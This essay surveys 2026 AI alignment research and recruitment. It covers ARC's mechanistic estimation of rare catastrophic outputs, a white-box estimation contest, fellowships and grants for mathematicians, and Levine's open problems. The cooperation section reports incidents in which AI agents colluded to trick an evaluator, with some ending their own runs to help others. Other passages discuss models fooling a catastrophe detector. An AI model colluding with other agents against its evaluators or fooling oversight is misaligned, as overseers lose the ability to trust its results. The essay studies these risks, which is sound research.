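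The new goal is about rarity. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three things are true of it at once. Each has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−18). At a million samples a second, it would take about 30,000 years to see one. But if an analysis of the weights shows that the three events are independent, we can estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them. Each event should turn up about once in a million samples, so this takes about three million samples, or three seconds. (That gives only a very rough estimate. With 300 million samples, the answer would typically be within about 17%.)

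This shortcut depends entirely on knowing that the events are independent. If they had a common cause and always happened together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. Estimating a network's behaviour this way therefore requires finding the connections between its parts. ARC imagines an algorithm that would make the estimate using an explanation in a formal language, and this explanation could be as long as the network itself.

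### The matching sampling principle

Let θ be a network's weights and x a random input. The network also takes a second input c, called the *context*, and we want its average output over all x for a given c. ARC's conjecture is roughly this:

*For every network architecture there is an estimator such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation no longer than a constant times the length of θ. Given θ, the explanation, a context c and any tolerance ε > 0, the estimator meets three conditions:*

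- **Time:** It takes at most a constant times as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
- **Error:** Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output.
- **Method:** It is mechanistic.

For ε = 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its typical error must be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation. Taking 10,000 random samples would achieve the same accuracy.

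ARC's first version of the principle was too easy to satisfy because it had no context. The explanation could include the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. A context of 1,000 bits prevents this, because there is an average for each of the 2^1000 possible contexts and the explanation is too short to list them. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts, since a particular context might encode a complicated program that the explanation doesn't cover.

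ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it roughly means deducing the answer from the network's structure. Suppose an explanation of a network suggests that its average output is 0 and gives no other information. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2^n, because it has information about only those 100 inputs. This looks absurd if the network always outputs 1, but ARC believes that such a striking regularity must have a short explanation, which the estimator should have been given.

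Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either for the whole network or for any object built from it. An estimator may still choose at random which inputs to check. The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" is a weakness because ordinary sampling already meets the conjecture's conditions on time and error, so the conjecture is interesting only if the estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC responds that its researchers agree well enough about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work.

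The principle requires an estimator only to match sampling because some networks have little structure to exploit. Suppose a function of 100 bits depends only on the first ten, and outputs 1 on about half of their 1,024 combinations, with no pattern. Even with an explanation of which bits matter, the estimator still has to check the combinations. If it has time for 512, it can check those and assume that half of the others give 1. Its expected squared error is then 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for 512 random samples. This improvement is much smaller than the saving in the example of the three rare events. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in cases like this will do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure.

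### Two layers by hand

ARC's main method is *cumulant propagation*, which it introduced in 2022. The method passes a summary of all the possible values through the network, one layer at a time, without running the network on any particular input. The summary consists of *cumulants*, which include the mean of a quantity (its first cumulant), its variance (the second), and joint cumulants of several quantities, such as their covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution is from a Gaussian, or bell curve, for which they are all zero.

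A typical unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. It then applies a function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Take two independent Gaussian inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8:

```
z                    = 0.6 x₁ + 0.8 x₂
mean of z            = 0
variance of z        = 0.6² + 0.8² = 1
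mean of ReLU(z)      = ∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399
variance of ReLU(z)  = 1/2 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341
```

Everything so far is exact. A second unit with weights 0.8 and −0.6 has the same mean and variance. Before the ReLU, its covariance with the first unit is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the two units are independent.

A unit in the next layer then subtracts the second output from the first and applies ReLU again. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682. If it were Gaussian, the mean after the ReLU would be √0.682 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329. This estimate is 17% higher than the true mean of 0.282 because the difference isn't Gaussian. For example, it is exactly zero a quarter of the time. The third cumulant is zero by symmetry, but correcting for the fourth lowers the estimate to 0.313.

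The approximation is much more accurate in wide networks, because a sum of many small contributions is close to Gaussian. If the last unit combined 256 independent outputs in the same way instead of two, the correction for the fourth cumulant would shrink from 5% to about 0.04%.

For a whole network, the algorithm works like this:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which are known.
2. At each multiplication by weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones.
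3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a polynomial that fits it well near the likely values, and use that to estimate the new cumulants up to some order K.
4. After the last layer, report the estimated mean.

A higher K gives more accurate estimates in a wide enough network, but it takes more computing. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 pairs and about 17 million triples to keep track of.

### Faster than sampling on random networks

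Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) analysed and tested this method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training starts. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over Gaussian inputs.

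For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε, because each run uses n² weights per layer and the number of runs needed grows as 1/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomials in place of ReLU, in the limit of large width. It applies only when ε is no larger than about 1/n, which at width 256 is roughly the accuracy of 65,000 samples.

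They got the factor of n by storing the cumulants in a compressed form. They also had to add corrections for cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once. A unit's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, whereas its covariance with another unit usually does, so a small relative error in the variances would spoil the result. Without these corrections, the estimate's error stopped falling with width.

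The experiments used ReLU networks, with about 17 billion samples per network to establish the correct answers. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the advantage was around 10 to 100, and in some cases the algorithm reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

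The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that it output 1 if a value exceeded a high threshold and 0 otherwise, which made the average output the probability of exceeding the threshold. Their algorithm used about as many operations as drawing 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, its error was under 30%. Sampling with the same number of operations would have about a 99% chance of producing no such event. The algorithm beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell close to 1 in 57 million.

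These estimates can also guide training. Ordinary training relies on sampled inputs, so it may never encounter a rare disaster. Training on a mechanistic estimate could in principle make the disaster less likely before it has ever happened. Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

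ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its algorithms often take more wall-clock time than sampling, because nobody has optimised them for real hardware, and that they get worse as networks get deeper. Most importantly, the algorithms assume that the weights are random, while training creates particular connections between units that they would drop as negligible. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimator every time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

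ARC has also tried the approach on random problems that don't involve networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that roughly match sampling at estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has, or how much of a sphere lies on a given side of each of several random planes. The methods do less well on the permanent, a quantity similar to a matrix's determinant but much harder to compute.

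### The network with 432 weights

ARC began its work on trained networks with very small ones. Its *AlgZoo* is a public collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on those that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest version that ARC describes in detail takes two numbers as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has ten weights and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. To find out why, ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the network compares a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other. In four regions the comparison always comes out right. In the other two, the multipliers should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,000, so the network errs only when the numbers are almost equal. This analysis predicts the error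 rate with a handful of calculations, where sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. ARC also used it to design a perfect version by hand. By ARC's method of counting surprise, the explanation uses about 40 bits, plausibly as many as training put in.

The next network reads three numbers and has 32 weights. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, and its estimates roughly match those from sampling. A larger network reads ten numbers, has 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what a few of its 16 units do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and others compute the largest number with one position left out. ARC used this to design a network by hand, with 22 such units and 99% accuracy. But most of the trained network's other units have dense connections that ARC couldn't disentangle, and it couldn't turn its partial understanding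 into a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

Matching sampling on this network is now an open challenge, and ARC would consider a solution a major breakthrough. The difficulty comes from the structure that training put in the network, not mainly from its size, since the random networks with four hidden layers in the May paper have about 330,000 weights. Any safety application would also have to deal with structure created by training.

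### The contest

In 2026 ARC announced a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve on its methods for random networks. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and as much help from AI as they liked. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd, which ran the contest, counted arithmetic operations instead of measuring running time, so that better hardware would give no advantage.

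Contrary to ARC's expectations, the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One entrant, skye_nygaard (2026), replaced random inputs with a fixed set spread very evenly over a sphere, and scored 4.2 times better than the random-sampling benchmark (*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*). Although the method uses no randomness, it isn't mechanistic, because it still assumes that the network behaves similarly on inputs outside the set.

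Another participant, jamesrahenry (2026), summarised the published entries with help from an AI in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. The census reports that one team improved cumulant propagation enough to reduce its error by 77% compared with the third-order version, but the result was still about eight times worse than using evenly spread inputs. The same team did better with a hybrid, which analysed the first nine layers mechanistically and used the result to correct an estimate from evenly spread inputs, reducing the error by about 18%. The organisers also removed two entries from the top of the public ranking that had better scores than any published technique could explain.

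The first phase was a difficult test for ARC's methods because its networks were 32 layers deep and only 256 units wide. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which was 1/8 in the first phase, compared with 1/64 for the four-layer networks in their paper. The organisers said they made the second phase's networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 units wide, a ratio of 1/64, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The second phase closed to entries on 17 October.

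The first phase is some evidence against ARC's hope that good mechanistic estimators are easy to find, since many people with AI assistance were looking. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that such an estimator exists. ARC also offered separate prizes for the most useful ideas. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC told contestants it was less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or on opaque AI-optimised code.

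### Watching the network learn

For trained networks, ARC plans to build the explanation during training. Most cryptographers believe that obfuscation can hide how a program works, and a finished network's weights might hide its workings just as well. A second program would therefore track the training and add each new piece of structure to the explanation as it appeared. ARC conjectures that this would take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe.

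Nobody yet knows what form the explanation should take. Winer's best guess is some kind of compression. For example, the rules of the games, the training code and a random seed determine all the weights of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. That description is very short, but using it means repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests adding longer descriptions that take less time to run. He says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

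### Matolcsi's obstacles

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who also worked on AlgZoo, wrote a sequence of posts about the agenda's obstacles in finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities. ARC drew attention to the posts on its blog. Winer answers that they came out before most of the recent progress and don't cover much of what ARC now considers central. His reply is fair but incomplete, since his own account of the agenda leaves some of the same problems open.

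One of them is that Wu and colleagues could write down the distribution of their inputs, but nobody can do that for the questions people ask a chatbot. Winer's solution is to learn about the inputs from samples and about the model only from its weights. Training has optimised the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nobody has optimised the inputs that way unless someone has tampered with the data.

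In the simplest case this even saves samples. Suppose we know that the inputs to a ReLU are Gaussian with variance 1, but not that their mean is 0. Averaging the outputs of T samples gives a squared error of about 0.34/T. If we use the samples only to estimate the mean input, and then calculate the average output from that estimate, the error is about 0.25/T. But this depends on knowing that the inputs are Gaussian. For real text, ARC would need a comparable mathematical description, and Winer says ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

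Mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's plan for noticing when an output looks safe for an unusual reason, is less developed. ARC wanted to use it against models that fool the catastrophe detector, by training them to avoid such outputs as well as openly catastrophic ones. Winer says that nobody has stated this as a precise conjecture and that he couldn't begin to explain how it would work. ARC has mostly put it aside while it tries to explain why models perform well. For now, even a perfect estimator would estimate only how often the detector raises an alarm.

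### Christiano's return

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, after working on AI safety for the US government. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach the most promising backup plan.

He thinks it rests on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network to behave that way, which he thinks is less likely than not. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include explaining trained models automatically, handling real-world data, and answering questions about behaviour that sampling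 can't. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the likelihood of failure, he expects the next few years of ARC's work to reduce that risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

These numbers are personal judgements that outsiders have little way to check. Christiano's other prediction is easier to check. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, which means by August 2027. He didn't specify which result would count as failure, but the network with 432 weights would be an obvious test. If ARC still couldn't match sampling on that network, it would be hard to believe that ARC was close to explaining a model with trillions of weights.

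Christiano has also joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a November 2026 podcast interview, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Christiano hopes that AI systems themselves will work out how to do it.

ARC had conjectured that mechanistic estimators could always do strictly better than sampling. With N samples, the expected squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so its total over every N is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. ARC's conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026) that this is possible for several kinds of problem, including random logic puzzles, but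 not in general. An internal OpenAI model had found the counterexample and the disproof in a joint project with ARC. The original, weaker principle that mechanistic estimators can match sampling is still open.

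## Recruitment routes and new institutions, 2022–2026

ARC's estimation contest was open to anyone with a computer. Most other routes into the field are conferences, courses, fellowships or grants that require an application. In 2013, a mathematician curious about alignment could try to get a place at one of MIRI's workshops. By 2026 there were many more options, including several that paid participants.

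### Conferences and courses

The easiest place to start is ILIAD, a five-day conference on mathematical approaches to alignment held every summer since 2024. Its organiser, Iliad, is an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. Iliad's announced speakers for the first conference included Murfet, Kosoy, Garrabrant and Wentworth, so a newcomer could compare several agendas in a week by talking to the people behind them. Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people in 2026. Tickets are free but require an application, and participants can run their own sessions.

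Iliad also runs the Intensive, a four-week, full-time course that began in London in April 2026. It covers a different topic each day, including singular learning theory, agent foundations and debate. Students get $5,000 towards travel and housing. Iliad mainly looks for mathematical ability, usually from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, but the bar wasn't very high at first. It accepted 16 of 40 applicants in April. Iliad told one reader, who wasn't a mathematics major, that courses in calculus and probability and ongoing self-study of linear algebra and real analysis would probably have been enough to get in.

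The course materials may reach more people than the course itself. Udell, writing for Iliad, announced that the materials had been released with exercises and solutions. The Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto, lists them as suggested reading and also refers students to lecture notes from similar courses by Levine at Cornell and Barak at Harvard.

People who do very well in the Intensive can go on to the Iliad Fellowship, about three months of mentored research. The autumn 2026 fellowship provided $6,000 a month for travel and housing, and Iliad chose fellows by "estimated mathematical strength". Iliad then added three more groups, starting in October, November and December, because of the number and quality of its applicants (Iliad, 2026). The fellowship only began in summer 2026, so it's too early to judge it by its research.

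### Fellowships with a mentor

MATS is older and much larger. Its theory track is a ten-week fellowship for people who are fluent in proofs or other formal reasoning, can work independently, and can write clearly about abstract ideas. MATS gives less weight to degrees than to formal work it can read. It expects fellows to produce a paper, report or formal result by the end, though many theory fellows need longer.

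A fellow's work depends on the mentor. Demski's fellows study when one limited reasoner can justifiably trust another. Demski describes a good fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". A philosopher with almost no mathematics might struggle to check proofs, and a mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which theorems are worth proving. Another group uses the theory of interactive proofs to study when AI systems can prove that their own outputs are correct, and often tests its ideas on real models.

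ARC also takes MATS fellows and gives them desks in its Berkeley office. Each fellow spends at least an hour a week, and often two or three, with a mentor, and typically spends about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. Earlier visitors have done useful work at ARC, including Gabriel Wu, who made his heuristic estimate of a small network's accuracy while visiting.

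Dovetail, an agent foundations group, offered a smaller, ARIA-funded fellowship in 2026. It was looking for people ready to do research at the level of graduate mathematics, from exceptional undergraduates to postdocs. Applicants didn't need to know any machine learning, but they had to live in the UK because of the funding. The pay was £30 an hour, or about £12,000 for ten weeks full-time.

Dovetail says that newcomers take about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the research problems fit together. That leaves four weeks of its ten-week fellowship for research, so Dovetail asked only for a write-up and warned that big results usually take longer. A fellowship of this length in agent foundations is probably best seen as a way to assess people for research jobs.

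### Grants arranged by discipline

Established academics may prefer to keep their jobs and apply for grants. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. The project had £27 million by then, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

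UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges the project's research agenda by academic discipline and tells readers to go straight to their own. A complexity theorist can now start with questions about complexity theory without first learning the rest of alignment. This should help with a problem MIRI had in 2013, when senior researchers complained that its questions took too much effort to understand.

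The winners come from many fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and what it should deliberately forget.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method designed to behave according to a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, theorists could study a training process they can describe exactly, instead of relying on theorems about Bayesian learners.

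### Mathematicians reconsider their careers

In 2026 academic mathematics began to look like a less secure career. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic reported that the company's AI, Claude, had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. OpenAI then announced that an unreleased model had solved ten major open problems.

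On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares it to the move that showed Go players in 2016 that a machine had overtaken them. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and nobody has read all of it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

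Mathematicians have reacted very differently. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 of them at their main international congress in July. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future, and used AI mostly as a research tool. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected AI to handle the technical details while people developed new theories. Tsimerman was much more pessimistic about the profession.

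Younger mathematicians tend to be more worried because their careers are less established. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), a survey of graduate students and postdocs by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, covers concerns about careers and the job market as one of its main topics.

Mathematicians have a good economic reason to worry about AI. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) points out that universities employ them partly to teach engineers and other students, who may stop needing those courses if they can use AI instead. Avigad advises mathematicians to take charge of the new tools and shape them for mathematical purposes.

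The usual way of judging young mathematicians, by their papers, is also becoming less reliable. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour. They want hiring departments to rely more on talks, discussions and oral exams, and not to treat papers alone as decisive.

Most of this evidence comes from before the Riemann proof, so it may understate how worried mathematicians are now. It also doesn't show that many of them are moving into alignment. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post on LessWrong, an academic mathematician describes senior researchers leaving for AI labs, some of them "without even having considered x-risk for five minutes". (X-risk is the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.)

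The mathematician had talked to about 20 people individually and persuaded them that the chance of such a catastrophe was above 5%. But when colleagues asked what they should do instead, the mathematician had no good answer. The main aim of the post was to stop them from helping to build more powerful AI, while recruiting them to alignment was "much more of a stretch goal".

### Levine's invitation

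Lionel Levine's September 2026 survey invites mathematicians to practise what he calls *civic* mathematics, choosing problems partly by how much the answers might help humanity. He arranged the survey by field so that readers can go directly to mathematics they already know.

| Field | Levine's question | One of the open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and game theory | When do AI agents cooperate? | How long must the proof searches be before two copies of FairBot cooperate? |
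| Probability and causality | What is an agent? | How many experiments does it take to work out an agent's picture of the world from its choices? |
| Algebra | What is a learned feature? | Can researchers separate two concepts inside a network if they usually occur together? |
| Analysis and geometry | Which solution does training find? | Do the solutions with the lowest learning coefficient always work in a way that people can read from the weights? |

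The problem about experiments starts from a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. To see the idea, suppose an agent chooses between two treatments. Treatment A cures a fraction *a* of patients with one form of a disease and nobody with the other form. Treatment B cures a fraction *b* of patients with the other form and nobody with the first. The agent can't tell which form a patient has, but it knows that the probability of the first form is α, which the experimenter can change. An agent that wants to cure people will switch treatments when both are equally likely to work:

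```
α × a = (1 − α) × b,   so   a/b = (1 − α)/α
```

If the agent switches at α = 1/3, its choices imply that A works twice as well against A's form of the disease as B does against the other. The experimenter learns this without looking inside the agent.

The answer is less exact if the agent is only nearly perfect. Suppose the true cure rates are 80% and 40%, and the agent may choose a treatment whose chance of success is up to two percentage points below the best. It could then switch anywhere between α = 0.317 and α = 0.35, so the experimenter would estimate the ratio to be between 1.86 and 2.16.

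Richens and Everitt proved that, with many experiments like this one, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects the agent's score. Their theorem covers almost all problems in which the agent's decision doesn't change the conditions that determine its score. But the observer must know exactly how likely the agent is to choose each action. Levine asks how many experiments are enough if each one reveals only a single choice. The theorem also assumes that the observer already knows the agent's goal, which is often what alignment researchers most want to find out. Levine notes that behaviour can't reveal both the goal and the model without further assumptions.

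The algebra problem comes from the way networks seem to store concepts. A network may have only thousands of independent directions in a layer but appear to represent millions of concepts. It can fit them in by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. For example, five concepts can share a plane if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring concepts are active at once, each reads as 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31 instead of 1. This error is tolerable if only a few concepts are active at any time.

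Researchers who want to read such a network have to find the directions from its activity. Mathematicians have proved that this is possible when concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations, but in real networks some concepts usually occur together, so a method might merge two of them into one. If it merged "the user asked for this" with "this is safe", someone reading the network could miss the cases where only one is true.

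One night in July, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems while Levine slept. He then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check that each was really open, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed were the starting point for Math for AI Safety (MAIS), an online repository that began with more than 100 pages of problems in eight research agendas. Levine invited other mathematicians to improve it.

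During these checks, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and suggested a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and Duclaux and colleagues proved a version of the theorem in Lean. So AI can catch mistakes in this literature. Whether a problem is relevant to safety is much harder to check, and "plausibly relevant" is a weak standard.

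Levine also links to the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, a collection of machine-checked proofs maintained by Mario Brčić. It includes verdicts on submitted solutions to the repository's problems. A mathematician can therefore solve a problem and find out whether the solution is right without joining a programme or taking up much of anyone's time.

### Resolution

The largest new institution is Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 as Sequent. Irving and Murfet founded it with colleagues from Timaeus and from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. They hoped to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

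The founders think that experiments at the AI labs are unlikely to justify confidence in a superintelligence before somebody trains it. They want reasons to expect that good behaviour in situations developers control will carry over to situations they can't. Those reasons could come from a better understanding of deep learning or from *asymptotic guarantees*, theorems that a training method makes unsafe behaviour as rare as required given enough data and training time. Resolution hopes to prove such theorems under simplifying assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It doesn't expect to prove the theorems for neural networks themselves.

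Combining groups makes sense for this plan because their results depend on one another. The theorems about debate, for instance, assume that both debaters find good strategies, and learning theorists might be able to determine whether training will find them.

In its first year, Resolution received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The guaranteed amount alone is almost 30 times what the same funder gave MIRI after its work on logical induction. Resolution says the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation.

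Much of the money will pay for AI. Resolution wants AI systems to do mathematics and run experiments, while people choose the questions and look for mistakes. Its founders argue that theory makes automation safer because a false idea would have to pass two checks, a proof and an experiment. They also plan to have models from different companies check each other's work. They admit that the proofs will be about simplified models and that automation may not work in time.

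The founders decided against working inside an AI lab, partly because most safety research at the labs has converged on a few experimental approaches. They also think they may find only obstacles, in which case they could warn people more easily from outside.

Resolution's agent foundations team has doubts about the automation plan. Its members are Gillen, Kaarel Hänni and the three reunited MIRI researchers. They are working on how minds form concepts, when one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen had worried that research on automating alignment might make AI more capable in general and leave less time to solve the problem. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will avoid this, but the team doesn't want joining to count as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

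### Too many applicants or too few?

MIRI complained of a shortage of talent in 2015, but by 2026 several organisations had far more applicants than places. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers. Resolution's learning theory team has reportedly stopped accepting applications because it had too many to handle.

The change for mathematicians is smaller than these figures suggest. MATS covers AI policy and experimental work as well as theory, and the same person can apply to several programmes. Iliad accepted 40% of its applicants in April, including people it might turn away later. Kosoy still has trouble finding people who can work on her research problems.

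The shortage now seems to be of experienced people, who are needed both to do the research and to supervise beginners. Demski offers each MATS fellow an hour a week and the whole group another two. With four fellows, that would take 60 hours over ten weeks, or a week and a half of full-time work, not counting time spent reading applications or drafts. MATS needs about 100 mentors for each group of 120 fellows. It now runs three fellowships a year instead of two, so it has to find mentors more often.

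Choosing applicants is hard too. An unsigned analysis of admissions to MATS (2026) compared applications from three earlier groups with mentors' later ratings. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. Coding test scores strongly predicted who got in but barely predicted how well they did afterwards. Mentors rated only admitted applicants, which makes applications look less informative than they are. Even so, MATS probably turns away many people who would have done as well as some of those it accepts.

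Dovetail's method is slower but may work better. After two interviews, it pays promising applicants £200 to spend six to ten hours on a research proposal. The proposal shows how an applicant thinks about the actual problems. However, Dovetail has to read every proposal closely, which is possible for a group of about four to six people but would be very difficult for 2,200.

MATS already uses language models to score applications, and Lean can check a proof submitted to Levine's repository, but neither can do much to teach a newcomer which definitions are worth making. Resolution's founders say that researchers acquire this kind of judgement through long experience and intensive mentorship, and that AI systems don't yet have it to the same degree as the best people.

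Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentorship. Its founders acknowledge that this may reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and that the experienced researchers they hire might otherwise have started other groups. They are talking to organisations that focus on training, and part of the grant is for research elsewhere. The agent foundations team plans to take interns and junior researchers only after it has recruited more experienced colleagues.

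## Which problems matter, and whether mathematical talent is well used

The new institutions can train and pay mathematicians, but they also need problems for them to work on. Few problems are exact enough to solve, as mathematicians want, and would also make real AI systems safer if solved, as funders want.

In 2022 a graduate student in mathematics asked on a forum, in *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*, for problems with elegant mathematics. Someone replied that nobody yet knew how to state most of the field's open problems precisely enough to settle them mathematically. The student enjoyed questions like whether a fast algorithm exists for a given mathematical problem, but not finding a mathematical problem inside a practical one, which they said seemed to be a lot of AI safety.

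Making a question exact can also remove what mattered about it. In Levine's example, a company wants its recommendation system to benefit users, but nobody defines "benefit", so the engineers measure how long people stay on the platform. That measure is exact, but content that leaves people angry or anxious can score well on it.

Theorems can go wrong in the same way. When two AIs debate, the one that is losing may gamble on a lie. Another reply to the student pointed out that the usual theorems about debate can't represent this gamble, because they replace the human judge with a deterministic algorithm that always reacts to the same lie in the same way.

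### The cost of cooperation

The safety question behind MAIS-01, the first open problem in Levine's survey, is when AI agents will cooperate with each other and whether they will do so against the people they work for. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of incidents in 2026, involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for the others, with no apparent benefit to themselves.

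The mathematical model is FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* considers a version that searches only for proofs of up to k characters. His theorem holds when k is large enough, and his example of such a k was 10^100, more characters than any computer could ever store. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a physical machine could cooperate this way.

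Levine's problem is roughly this:

*Fix a proof system S. Suppose S has a proof, at most k symbols long, of "if S proves P, then P". Find the smallest F for which S must then have a proof of P with at most F(k, |P|) symbols, where |P| is the length of P.*

Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of P exists, and the problem asks how long it has to be. The standard argument for the theorem gives a rough upper limit. It first uses the k-symbol proof to prove an intermediate sentence, and then has to show, inside S, that this first proof exists:

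```
length of the proof of P ≈ (k + a) + E(k + a)
```

Here a covers the extra steps, which depend on P, and E(n) is the number of symbols needed in S to confirm that a given n-symbol proof is valid. Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system. With the invented values E(n) = 100n, k = 10,000 and a = 5,000, the proof of P would have about 1.5 million symbols. The task is to find the real values for a standard system and determine how much shorter the proof could be.

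Levine also asks for an explicit search limit above which two copies of FairBot cooperate. A single general proof can cover every limit above some threshold. Critch estimates that applying a general proof of N symbols to a particular limit k produces a proof of about 2N + log₂ k symbols, where log₂ k is roughly the number of symbols needed to write k. If N were 1.5 million, each program would need to search proofs of just over 3 million characters, about the length of *War and Peace*. Critch's theorem also requires the solver to show, within the proof system itself, that the search limit eventually exceeds the length of the proofs the argument needs.

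The exact statement captures very little of the original worry. P can be any sentence, so the problem mentions no agents and no people for them to betray. Even the version with two FairBots doesn't distinguish honest teamwork from a conspiracy. The programs can read each other's complete code, whereas real AI agents may know little more than that they come from the same company. Real agents also don't normally decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs.

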